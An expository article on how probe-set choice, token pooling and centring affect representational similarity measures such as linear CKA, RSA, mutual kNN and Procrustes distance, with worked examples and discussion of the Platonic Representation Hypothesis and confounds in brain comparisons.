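# How the choice of inputs and token pooling affects measured similarity between neural network representations

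## From a set of inputs to a similarity score

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, in a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers called activations. The activations at a chosen layer are the model's *representation* of that input. Two networks trained separately almost never produce the same numbers, because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. They may still arrange inputs similarly, with cats close to dogs and both far from trucks. Representational similarity measures use a single number to express how closely two such arrangements agree.

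Researchers use similarity scores in many ways. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, list studies of how networks change during training, how width and depth affect them, and how supervised and unsupervised training differ. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds choosing a model for transfer learning and comparing networks with brain recordings. In interpretability, which studies what a network's activations encode, similarity bears on whether a finding in one model will hold in another. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that detailed findings may transfer more readily if models converge on the same internal representations. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) starts from the related premise that a fitted map can carry tools between two models if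 both encode enough features as directions in similarly organised spaces. These tools include steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) uses similarity scores to argue that models grow more alike as they grow more capable. Much of the recent debate about measurement concerns its evidence.

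### From inputs to two matrices

The researcher first chooses *n* inputs, called the *probe set*, and feeds them to both models. If one model takes images and the other takes text, the researcher uses pairs, such as photographs and their captions, and gives each model its half.

Researchers next choose a layer from each model. Any layer can be used, and there is no agreed way to match layers between networks of different depths. Some researchers compare layers at the same relative depth, while others compare every pair of layers and keep the best match.

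A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models and many vision models, produces a separate vector for each token of a text (a word or piece of a word) or each patch of an image. The similarity measures below take one vector per input, so a *pooling* rule must reduce these vectors to one. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all tokens. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector. Vision transformers often have an extra "class token" that gathers information about the whole image, and researchers can keep only its vector.

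The result is a *representation matrix* for each model, with one row per input and one column per activation dimension. The two models' matrices are *X* (*n* rows, width *d*₁) and *Y* (*n* rows, width *d*₂), where the widths may differ. Their rows are in the same order, so row 17 of *X* and row 17 of *Y* belong to the same input.

The researcher then usually *centres* the matrices by subtracting from each column its average over the probe set, and sometimes rescales the whole matrix or each row to a standard length. Finally, a formula turns *X* and *Y* into a score.

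A single score is hard to interpret, so most papers report a *similarity curve*, which plots scores against layer depth, model size, model ability or training time. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) reports an early example, using small image classifiers of increasing width trained from different random starting points. Similarity between networks of the same width rose towards 1 as width increased, and early layers approached 1 at smaller widths than late layers did. Claims of convergence depend on the slope of such a curve. A measurement choice that raises every score equally leaves the slope unchanged, but one that raises scores more for large models than for small ones can create an upward slope by itself.

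### The measures

The familiar cosine similarity does a different job. For two inputs *i* and *j* in one model it is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(x_i,x_j)=\frac{x_i\cdot x_j}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}$$

This compares two inputs *within one model*. The cosine between model A's vector for a photograph and model B's vector for the same photograph is generally not useful. The vectors may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the seventh dimension of A has no particular connection with the seventh dimension of B. Kriegeskorte and Kievit's *Representational geometry* explains a solution from neuroscience, which is to compute the distances between inputs separately in each system and then correlate the two sets of distances. This avoids having to match units between the systems.

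**Linear CKA**, short for centred kernel alignment with a linear kernel, applies that idea to dot products. For centred matrices, Kornblith and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm, marked *F*, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The numerator looks like a comparison of columns, but it equals a sum over pairs of inputs:

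$$\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i,j}(x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j)$$

Each pair of inputs contributes the product of its dot products in the two models. A pair raises the score when both models place its two inputs on the same side of the average, or when both place them on opposite sides.

Linear CKA stays the same when either model's activation space is rotated (including reflections and reordering of units) or when all its activations are multiplied by one positive constant. It does change under an invertible linear map that stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues intended this. They proved that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map gives the same result for any two full-rank representations once the width reaches the number of inputs, which makes it useless for wide networks. They also argued that the relative size of directions carries information,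 since networks trained from different starting points develop similar large directions. They compared layers across ten ten-layer networks with the same architecture. With linear CKA, the corresponding layer in another network was the most similar one 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression.

The drawback is that directions with large variance dominate the score. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured this effect in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* by deleting principal components from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with the smallest. They had to remove 97% of the components before linear CKA showed a difference as large as that between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting sentiment from the representation had fallen from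 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

**RSA**, representational similarity analysis, correlates two lists of distances, one per model, each covering all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(\{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert\}_{i<j},\ \{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert\}_{i<j}\big)$$

An RSA score based on Euclidean distances does not change when a representation is rotated, uniformly scaled or shifted by a constant vector. RSA has other versions, including the original one in neuroscience, which used correlations between activation patterns instead of Euclidean distances and compared the lists using rank correlation. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, showed that one version is equivalent to linear CKA. This version uses squared Euclidean distances, centres the two distance matrices by rows and columns, and computes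 the cosine between them. Skipping the centring can change the score. Williams gives an example of three points in a plane for which linear CKA is 0 and the uncentred version is about 1/3, the lowest value the uncentred version can take for any three points in a plane.

**Mutual kNN** discards most of the distances. For each input it finds the *k* nearest other inputs in each model and counts the overlap:

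$$m_{\mathrm{NN}}=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i}\lvert A_i\cap B_i\rvert$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of *k* nearest neighbours of input *i* in the first model, and $B_i$ is the corresponding set in the second. A score of 1 means that every input has the same *k* nearest neighbours in both models. The neighbours come from a set of inputs called the *gallery*, which in most studies is the probe set itself. If nearness is measured by cosine similarity, rotating or uniformly scaling the representations does not change the score, but adding a constant vector to all of them can.

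**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** takes the opposite route and does match the two spaces, by the best rotation *Q*:

$$d^2(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$$

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. By construction, rotation doesn't change the distance. Scaling and constant shifts would, so Ding and colleagues first centre each matrix and divide it by its Frobenius norm. The squared distance then lies between 0 (identical up to rotation) and 2. In their deletion test, this distance detected the damage to BERT somewhat earlier than linear CKA did, when about 85% of components had been deleted.

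### A calculation by hand

Take two invented models of width 2 and a probe set of four photographs.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (12, 1) | (11, 2) |
| dog | (12, −1) | (11, −2) |
| car | (8, 1) | (9, 2) |
| truck | (8, −1) | (9, −2) |

In both models, the first number separates animals from vehicles and the second separates the smaller of each kind from the larger. The first column averages 10 and the second averages 0 in both models, so centring leaves A with (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and B with (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2), (−1, −2). The photographs therefore differ mainly by kind in model A and mainly by size in model B.

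The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between A's columns and B's columns. The two first columns have a dot product of 8, as do the two second columns, and the mixed dot products are 0, so the numerator is 64 + 64 = 128. A's columns are uncorrelated and have squared lengths 16 and 4, so the norm of $X^\top X$ is √(16² + 4²) = √272. Model B has the same squared lengths in the other order, and therefore the same norm. Linear CKA is 128/(√272 × √272) = 128/272, or 0.47.

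The sum over pairs also gives 128, and its terms show how much each pair contributes. Cat and truck have a dot product of −5 in both models, so they contribute +25. Cat and dog have a dot product of 3 in A and −3 in B, so they contribute −9. Each photograph paired with itself contributes 25, so the four self-pairs account for 100 of the 128, which is one reason scores from few inputs tend to be high.

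Small changes to the recipe move the result a long way. Leave out the centring, and the same formula returns 0.99, because the offset of 10 that all the vectors share swamps everything that distinguishes the photographs. Multiply A's second column by 4, an invertible linear map, and A becomes exactly twice B after centring, so linear CKA jumps from 0.47 to 1. The other measures disagree with linear CKA and, depending on their settings, with themselves:

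| Measure on the four photographs | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.47 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, ordinary correlation | −0.16 |
| RSA, Euclidean distances, rank correlation | 0.50 |
| Cosine between squared distances, no centring | 0.79 |
| Mutual kNN, cosine, *k* = 1, centred vectors | 0 |
| Mutual kNN, cosine, *k* = 1, raw vectors | 1 |
| Mutual kNN, cosine, *k* = 2, centred vectors | 1 |
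| Squared Procrustes distance, centred and normalised (0 = identical) | 0.40 |

Using only four inputs exaggerates these effects, but none of the rows contains an error. Before centring, the cat's nearest neighbour is the car in both models. After centring, it is the dog in A and the car in B, so the models share no nearest neighbours.

### Two models and a distribution of inputs

If we remove the car, keep both models the same, and centre again on the three remaining photographs, linear CKA rises from 0.47 to 0.64. Kind and size were uncorrelated across the four photographs, but they correlate at 0.5 across these three because the only remaining vehicle is large. The direction that dominates A therefore now overlaps with the direction that dominates B. Part of the measured similarity between the models comes from this correlation in the probe set.

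Four photographs are all there is in this toy world. In practice the probe set is a sample from something larger, such as the images or sentences a researcher might have drawn, and the score from the sample estimates a quantity defined over that larger population. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, write the quantity out as an expectation over pairs of inputs, and Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, do the same with the input distribution, *P*, named explicitly. Let *f* and *g* be the functions that take an input to its pooled vector in each model. Define the centred dot product for *f* as

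$$\bar k(u,u')=\big(f(u)-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big)\cdot\big(f(u')-\mathbb{E}_P[f]\big)$$

and $\bar h$ likewise for *g*. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}_P(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{u,u'\sim P}\big[\bar k(u,u')\,\bar h(u,u')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{u,u'\sim P}\big[\bar k(u,u')^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}_{u,u'\sim P}\big[\bar h(u,u')^2\big]}}$$

where *u* and *u′* are two inputs drawn independently from *P*. The distribution enters three times: in the average over pairs on top, in the two averages underneath, and in the mean that centring subtracts. There is no version of the formula without it. The layer and the pooling rule sit inside *f* and *g*, so a switch from mean pooling to last-token pooling puts different functions into the formula even though the network's weights have not moved. "The similarity of model A and model B" is an incomplete phrase until someone names the inputs, the layers and the pooling.

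If *P* gives each of the four photographs a probability of one quarter, the toy models' exact score is 0.47. Dropping the car changes *P*, and the exact score under the new distribution is 0.64. There is no single true score that both numbers estimate. This dependence on *P* is separate from sampling error, which is the gap between the score on a finite probe set and its value under the distribution that supplied the probe set. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, who introduced the centred alignment of kernels in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012), worked out this gap for the average of the unnormalised numerator, where it shrinks in proportion to one over the number of inputs. Xiong and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists for the full ratio. Adding more inputs from the same distribution reduces sampling error, but it does not remove differences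 between scores that come from using different distributions.

Real models show the dependence too. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to a group of language models from eight families and computed linear CKA on the vector at the last input token. The average score across pairs of models was 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that ten or more solved. Among mathematics problems, the order reversed. The two sets contain 201 and 224 problems, so the number of inputs explains little of the difference, but both scores are probably inflated because the models are over a thousand dimensions wide. The score varied far more with layer than with difficulty. It was 0.875 in layers before the point where a classifier could first tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after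 it. These two scores would lead to opposite conclusions about whether an interpretability finding from one of these models carries over to another.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its protocol

Huh and colleagues hypothesise that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, because they see images and texts as shadows of one underlying world, which models trained on either recover more and more fully. They suggest that scale should drive this convergence because fewer representations are suitable for a model that has to solve more tasks, and a larger model is more likely to be able to learn the best one.

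The main experiment compares language models with vision models on 1,024 image–caption pairs from WIT, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia. Huh and colleagues represent each image by the vision model's class token and each caption by the average of the language model's token vectors. They scale each vector to length 1 and cut off activation values above the 95th percentile, because transformers tend to produce a few extreme ones. The score is mutual kNN with *k* = 10. They couldn't know in advance which layers of the two models might be most similar, so they score every pair of layers and report the highest result.

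The scores rise roughly linearly with how well each language model predicts text, and stronger vision models score higher as well. A second experiment compares 78 vision models on 1,000 images of places from the Places-365 dataset, again with *k* = 10. Models that do well on more of the 19 classification tasks tested resemble each other more than weak models do.

The scores are modest even where the trend is clear. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.135 on the same 1,024 pairs for one such case, the vision model DINOv2 compared with the language model OpenLLaMA. This means the two models share an average of 1.35 of an input's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance.

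Huh and colleagues also tested some alternatives to this protocol. Using the caption's last token instead of the average gave no strong signal. Wrapping the caption in a prompt before taking the last token restored the trend, with slightly lower scores. Linear CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They dropped it because, they argued, it counts all pairs of inputs, including pairs such as an orange and Bill Gates whose exact distance may not matter. The trend faded as they expanded the neighbourhoods step by step to the whole set of 1,024. Their reason for preferring a local measure is defensible, but that preference also narrows the finding, which concerns near neighbours among about a thousand Wikipedia items under average pooling.

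Koepke and colleagues also point out that the set-up implicitly matches each image to exactly one caption and each caption to one image, whereas in the world a photograph has many valid descriptions and a description fits many photographs. They conclude that the evidence for convergence is much weaker than later work has assumed, and that image and text models share coarse categories but not finer structure. By their account, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that the apparent convergence on global measures such as CKA largely disappears after calibration against a null baseline, while agreement on near neighbours survives.

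## How the make-up of the input set weights the score

A change of coordinates shows why directions with large variance dominate linear CKA, as they did in Ding and colleagues' deletion test. Describe each representation matrix by its principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by how much variance they capture. Write $\lambda_a$ for the variance of component *a* in the first model, $\mu_b$ for the variance of component *b* in the second, and $r_{ab}$ for the correlation between the two over the probe set. Rotation leaves linear CKA unchanged, so the score is exactly

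$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}\lambda_a\,\mu_b\,r_{ab}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_a\lambda_a^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_b\mu_b^2}}$$

The score weights each squared correlation between two components by the product of their variances. If two models share one component of variance 9 and another of variance 1, agreement on the first counts 81 times as much as agreement on the second. These variances depend on the inputs as well as on the models. For example, the direction that separates dogs from cars has high variance when the inputs include both, but almost none when they are all dogs.

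### One shared axis and ten unrelated ones

In an invented example, two models of width 11 process a probe set that is half dogs and half cars. In both models the first dimension is +3 for every dog and −3 for every car, so its variance is 9. The other ten dimensions have variance 1 each and encode details within a class. These details are uncorrelated with class and unrelated between the two models, perhaps pose in one and background in the other.

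Only the class axis correlates between the models, so the numerator of linear CKA is 9 × 9 = 81. The denominator is the geometric mean of the two models' sums of squared variances. Each sum is 81 + 10 = 91, so linear CKA is 81/91, or 0.89.

Now use only the dogs. The first dimension equals 3 for every input, and centring turns it into a column of zeros. The ten unrelated details are all that remain, and linear CKA is 0. The models have not changed. (Both scores are exact values for the distribution; a finite sample of dogs would score somewhat above 0.)

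Between the two extremes, the score follows the mixture:

| Share of dogs | Variance of the class axis | Linear CKA | Squared Procrustes distance (0 = identical, 2 = unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| 80% | 5.76 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 3.24 | 0.51 | 1.51 |
| 95% | 1.71 | 0.23 | 1.71 |
| 99% | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.93 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the balanced set, the class axis holds 9 of the 19 units of variance but produces a score of 0.89, because the score weights directions by squared variance. Procrustes distance weights them by variance and puts the same two models about halfway between identical and unrelated, though it still depends on the mixture of inputs.

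Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the same square law for a simpler change. They replaced one principal component of a dataset, number *k*, with random noise of equal variance and compared the result with the original:

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Linear CKA weights each component by the square of its variance, so losing a component with a tenth of the largest one's variance lowers the score only a hundredth as much as losing the largest would. The formula for normalised Bures similarity, a close relative of Procrustes distance, is the same except that the variances are not squared. Recordings from monkey brains in five experiments followed both predictions.

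The weighting can also produce a low score for models that agree. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that linear CKA need not approach 1 even when two models compute the same function from the same essential features, because scaling or duplicating a feature changes its weight. The toy models of the four photographs, which scored 0.47, are an example.

### Inputs that start out alike

Two photographs of ships on blue water have similar pixels, so almost any network, trained or not, will give them similar activations in its first layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls this similarity between inputs their population structure and treats it as a confounder, a third factor that makes two things correlate without either influencing the other.

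Their demonstration uses ResNet-18, an image classifier, and 20 photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small images. They made two "random" networks by adding heavy noise to every parameter of a trained one. In the first layer, the two random networks had a linear CKA of 0.99. The trained network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although these two should share many low-level features. Using so few images inflates CKA by itself, so population structure may not explain all of the 0.99.

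*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern with a different design. It compared a network trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels, and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, but their filters looked drastically different, and tests with simple classifiers showed that the features were not equally useful. Kapoor (2025) tracked networks through training and found that nearly all of their eventual alignment appeared within the first pass over the data, well before accuracy levelled off. Kapoor attributes this to shared input statistics and architecture, not to convergence on a solution to the task.

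Cui and colleagues correct for the confounder by regression:

1. Compute the matrix $K^0$ of dot products between all pairs of raw inputs, and the corresponding matrices $K^1$ and $K^2$ for the two models' representations.
2. For each model, find the multiple of $K^0$ that best fits its own matrix by least squares. Treating each matrix as one long list of numbers, the coefficient is $\hat\alpha = (K^0\cdot K)/(K^0\cdot K^0)$.
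3. Subtract the fitted part, leaving $K-\hat\alpha K^0$. This residual describes pairs that the model places closer together or further apart than their raw similarity predicts.
4. The residual may have negative eigenvalues, which no matrix of dot products can have. Delete them and rescale what is left.
5. Compute CKA between the two repaired residuals.

The version for RSA uses distances in place of dot products, skips the fourth step and compares the residuals by rank correlation.

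Apart from the eigenvalue repair, and provided the raw inputs are centred, this is the arithmetic of partial correlation. If the models score *c* against each other, and *a* and *b* against the raw inputs, the corrected score is

$$\frac{c-ab}{\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}}$$

With all three at 0.95, the corrected score is 0.49. Raising *a* and *b* to 0.97 lowers it to 0.15. In early layers, where models stay close to their inputs, the correction divides one small number by another, so small errors in the three values change the corrected score a lot.

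On the 20 photographs, the correction reversed the order of the scores, giving 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained and fine-tuned pair. Larger tests gave mixed but mostly favourable results.

| Test by Cui and colleagues | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trained pairs that score clearly above random pairs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Share of noisier copies ranked correctly, across 19 kinds of image corruption | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
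| The same, on different inputs from one kind of image | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation with similarity of image domains | 0.68 | 0.75 | | |
| Rank correlation with similarity of languages | −0.23 | 0.72 | | |
| Rank correlation with accuracy differences on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 | | |

The first test compared a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and used 50 pairs of random networks as the baseline. Corrected CKA detected every trained pair in the third and fourth of eight blocks of layers, where ordinary CKA detected none. No measure detected any beyond the fourth block. For the second and third tests, Cui and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to copies of a trained network and checked whether each copy scored reliably higher than the next, noisier one.

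The language test is the strongest evidence for the correction. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model, separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, and compared each fine-tuned model with the original on text in the fine-tuning language. The original was trained on more English than any other language, so they expected fine-tuning on Russian to change it more than fine-tuning on English. Yet ordinary CKA was surprisingly high for Russian, because each comparison used a different probe set and the Russian one made both models' representations look alike. The correction has almost no benefit in the last row of the table, where both correlations are close to zero.

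The correction assumes that a model's similarity matrix depends linearly on the similarity of the raw inputs. Cui and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 by adding nonlinear terms to the regression, which barely improved the fit, although they helped slightly in the deepest layers. The correction also assumes that the errors for different pairs of inputs are independent. This is doubtful because every input appears in many pairs, but a standard test for correlated errors found no problem.

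Regressing out raw input similarity can also remove similarity that the models learned. If images of ships resemble one another in pixels and both models have learned the concept of a ship, the regression deletes some of that learned agreement. Cui and colleagues accept that the input structure is worth keeping in some neuroscience applications. They also expect ordinary CKA to lead to similar conclusions as the corrected version when all comparisons use a single dataset. For deep layers, they tried regressing out the previous layer instead of the raw input. This distinguished trained networks from random ones better, but it discards everything the earlier layers contributed.

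### Dogs and cars

Subtracting pixel similarity does little to remove the effect of categories that it doesn't capture. A white poodle on grass may be closer, pixel by pixel, to a white van on grass than to a black poodle indoors. Trained classifiers still represent the two poodles similarly, which raises the measured similarity between the classifiers.

The main criticism of CKA in *Dogs aren't Cars* is that the measure mixes agreement on categories with agreement on individual images, and that agreement on categories dominates the score on any probe set with many categories. The evidence comes from a competition that Re-Align, a workshop on representational alignment, ran for the ICLR 2026 conference. Entrants had a pool of 141 vision models. In one track they chose 20 models to maximise the average pairwise CKA, and in the other they chose 1,000 images to minimise it across the models.

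The winning image entry, Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, starts from the same algebra as the worked example. Split each representation matrix into class averages *M* and deviations from them *W*. With *H* as the matrix that performs centring, the centred dot products are

$$H(MM^\top+MW^\top+WM^\top+WW^\top)H$$

With several well-separated classes, the first term dominates. With one class, every row of *M* is the same, so centring removes it and leaves only $HWW^\top H$. The entrants therefore picked 1,000 images from 6,250 ImageNet photographs of 118 dog breeds and seven wild relatives. Average CKA across the models was about 0.446, the lowest in the competition. The entry in 72nd place had about 0.607, so the choice of images alone moved the average by 0.16.

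The result does not isolate the effect of limiting the images to one category, because the entrants also searched for the dog images that models disagreed on most. They used 25 of the models and hundreds of thousands of trial swaps in that search, and they reported no score for 1,000 dog images chosen at random. Re-Align's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* describes a rival entry that was not limited to one category. It used 700 images from ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles, and 300 from ImageNet, also selected for disagreement between models. Average CKA was about 0.455, almost as low as with the dogs.

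Restricting the inputs to dogs removes the coarse categories but leaves the fine ones. The 118 breeds are themselves ImageNet categories, which classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned to separate. The claim in *Dogs aren't Cars* that the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely is therefore too strong. Some of the remaining score of 0.446 may come from the models separating breeds in similar ways.

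A second set of results concerns the number of categories. Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* reports that one group of 20 models had an average CKA of 0.96 on Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes, 0.75 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 0.68 on the competition's hidden images. This order fits the category account. However, the entrants chose those 20 models because they scored highly on Imagenette, which would favour that dataset. They also used only 500 images from each of the two public collections, and CIFAR-100 images are much smaller. Three other groups, two of them not selected on Imagenette alone and one picked by hand, also scored higher on Imagenette than on CIFAR-100.

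An input set with many categories does not guarantee a high score either. The Re-Align entry *Maximally Disagreeing Images CKA-Weighted Multi-Scale Divergence for Red Team Stimulus Selection* found 20 vision models with an average pairwise CKA of 0.087 on 2,048 ImageNet images. This figure is an extreme, because the entry searched for dissimilar models and used a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. Even on such a set, models can differ in how strongly they separate the categories, how they arrange them, and how much other variation they carry.

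In *Dogs aren't Cars*, the entrants expected vision transformers to agree most. The winning group, described in Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, instead consisted mostly of small convolutional networks, an older design that passes small filters across an image, and had an average CKA of 0.759. On the entrants' two practice datasets, the small networks scored 0.675 and 0.649, while a group made up only of vision transformers scored 0.493 and 0.392. The proposed explanation is that small models lack the capacity for idiosyncratic representations, so their representations contain little beyond the category signal that any competent classifier produces.

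If that is right, high CKA can indicate limited capacity, which would complicate reading rising similarity among larger models as convergence on reality. But the explanation remains a conjecture, because the report does not split the small models' agreement into its category and within-category parts. A group of larger convolutional networks also scored nearly as high, at 0.736, and the small-model group, which scored highest, includes VGG-11, a network with more than 100 million parameters.

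### A few inputs can set the score

A category is a large block of inputs, but a small block can dominate as well if it lies far enough from the rest. Davari and colleagues proved how far this can go. Take a centred representation matrix *X* and make a copy. In the copy, leave a fraction ρ of the inputs where they are (a subset *S*, at most half) and move all the others the same distance *c* in the same direction. As *c* grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

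$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\cdot\sqrt{D},\qquad D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\bar x_S$ is the average vector of the inputs left in place, the denominator is the average squared length of all vectors, and *D* estimates how many dimensions the representation effectively uses. After a large enough move, the gap between moved and unmoved inputs accounts for nearly all the variation in the copy, so the score depends on how strongly the original already separated those two groups.

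In the dog-and-car model, moving all the cars further from the dogs lowers CKA between the model and its altered copy only from 1 to 0.94, because the class axis already dominated. Moving a random half of the inputs, including both dogs and cars, lowers it to about 0. By the same formula, moving one typical input out of 10,000 far enough away lowers CKA to about 0.0002, although the other 9,999 vectors are unchanged.

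In the toy model, one input in 10,000 has to move by about 70 times the typical vector's length before CKA falls to two-thirds. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to produce such a large shift, but outlier tokens in language models can have extremely large activations. Conversely, if two otherwise unrelated models both place the *same* input very far from the others, their CKA approaches 1. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues in which a few dominant images accounted for the high similarity among the later layers of large networks.

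Larger groups of points can lower CKA by moving a much shorter distance. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and shifted one cube. Distances within each cube stayed the same and the cubes remained separate, but CKA fell quickly below 0.2, towards the limit of 0.11 given by the formula. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they then shifted the representations of one class in a direction that crossed no class boundary. CKA went to 0, although a single linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy.

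They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores, using an objective that combined keeping a network's original outputs with matching a target table of similarities between its layers. With only a slight loss of performance, they obtained a network whose first and last layers looked highly similar, and others whose tables formed comic pictures. In a network trained to make all its layers similar, a plot of the last hidden layer showed that a group of images from a single class had moved away from the rest. This is the subset shift described in the theorem, although the training objective did not specify it.

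Cloos and colleagues started from random noise and optimised it to resemble recordings from monkey brains, using one similarity measure at a time. When they maximised CKA, the synthetic data captured the recordings' largest principal component early and the smaller ones only at very high scores. In one set of recordings, monkeys judged either the colour or the motion of dots. Even a CKA near 1 with these recordings did not guarantee that a classifier could decode which feature the monkey was attending to as accurately from the synthetic data as from the recordings. Optimising two measures together showed that a high Procrustes score implies a high CKA, but data with a high CKA can have a wide range of Procrustes scores.

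Ordinary research does not usually involve an adversary optimising the score, and Davari and colleagues say that the changes they studied may never arise in many applications. Their warning is about comparisons where the training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, such as those between downloaded models. Based on their theorem, researchers can check a probe set with little compute by deleting the most extreme inputs, or one group of inputs at a time, and seeing whether the score changes.

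### Confounded stimuli in comparisons with brains

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they use RSA to compare networks with brains. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, distinguish two effects. In a "mimic effect", systems that use different features of the stimuli get a high score because those features vary together. For example, a system that registers only shape and one that registers only shininess will get a high score on balloons, light bulbs and dogs, because balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects. In a "modulation effect", the score for the same two systems changes with the stimuli. They illustrate both effects with two invented systems, one sensitive to the distance between inputs and the other to the angle. The score is high on a set of birds and bicycles, where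 distance and angle vary together, and low on a set of dogs and aeroplanes, where they don't.

The researchers trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and others on copies with one coloured pixel whose position indicated the class. The networks trained on the copies relied entirely on the pixel and performed near chance without it. When the researchers arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them matched the ordinary network's distances between classes, the RSA score between the two kinds of network was close to that between two networks trained on ordinary images. The score was much lower when the positions were arranged differently or the test images lacked the pixels.

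The method also worked for comparisons with brains. When the researchers arranged small marker patches to match distances in a monkey's visual cortex, a network that relied on the patches scored as high as one trained on natural images. For human recordings, they placed the pixels according to the category hierarchy, without using the brain data. Animate things were near each other, and faces were nearer to other faces than to bodies. These positions were enough to match the score of a network trained on natural images, but random positions were not. Any feature that follows the category hierarchy could therefore produce the published resemblance between networks and human visual cortex.

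The researchers introduced these confounds themselves, so the evidence shows only that similar ones could drive the published scores. Showing that they do would require identifying the feature responsible. The same requirement limits corrections such as the regression on raw inputs, which can subtract a confounder only once it has been measured. *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, 2024) recommends changing the images experimentally so that the competing features no longer vary together.

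### Shared categories as real agreement

Two models that both represent dogs and cars as far apart have something in common, and a researcher may want to measure that similarity. Dujmović and colleagues present a philosophical version of this argument. On a holist view, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other representations, so two systems with the same distances between their representations represent the world alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues respond that the distances still depend on the stimuli, and that a psychologist often needs to know whether a system recognises objects by shape or by surface, which matching distances cannot show.

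The reply is strongest when it is about how models arrange categories. A classifier can learn to tell dogs, wolves and cars apart without placing dogs nearer to wolves than to cars. Models that agree on this arrangement therefore share more than they needed to match the labels, even if some of the agreement comes from the pixels.

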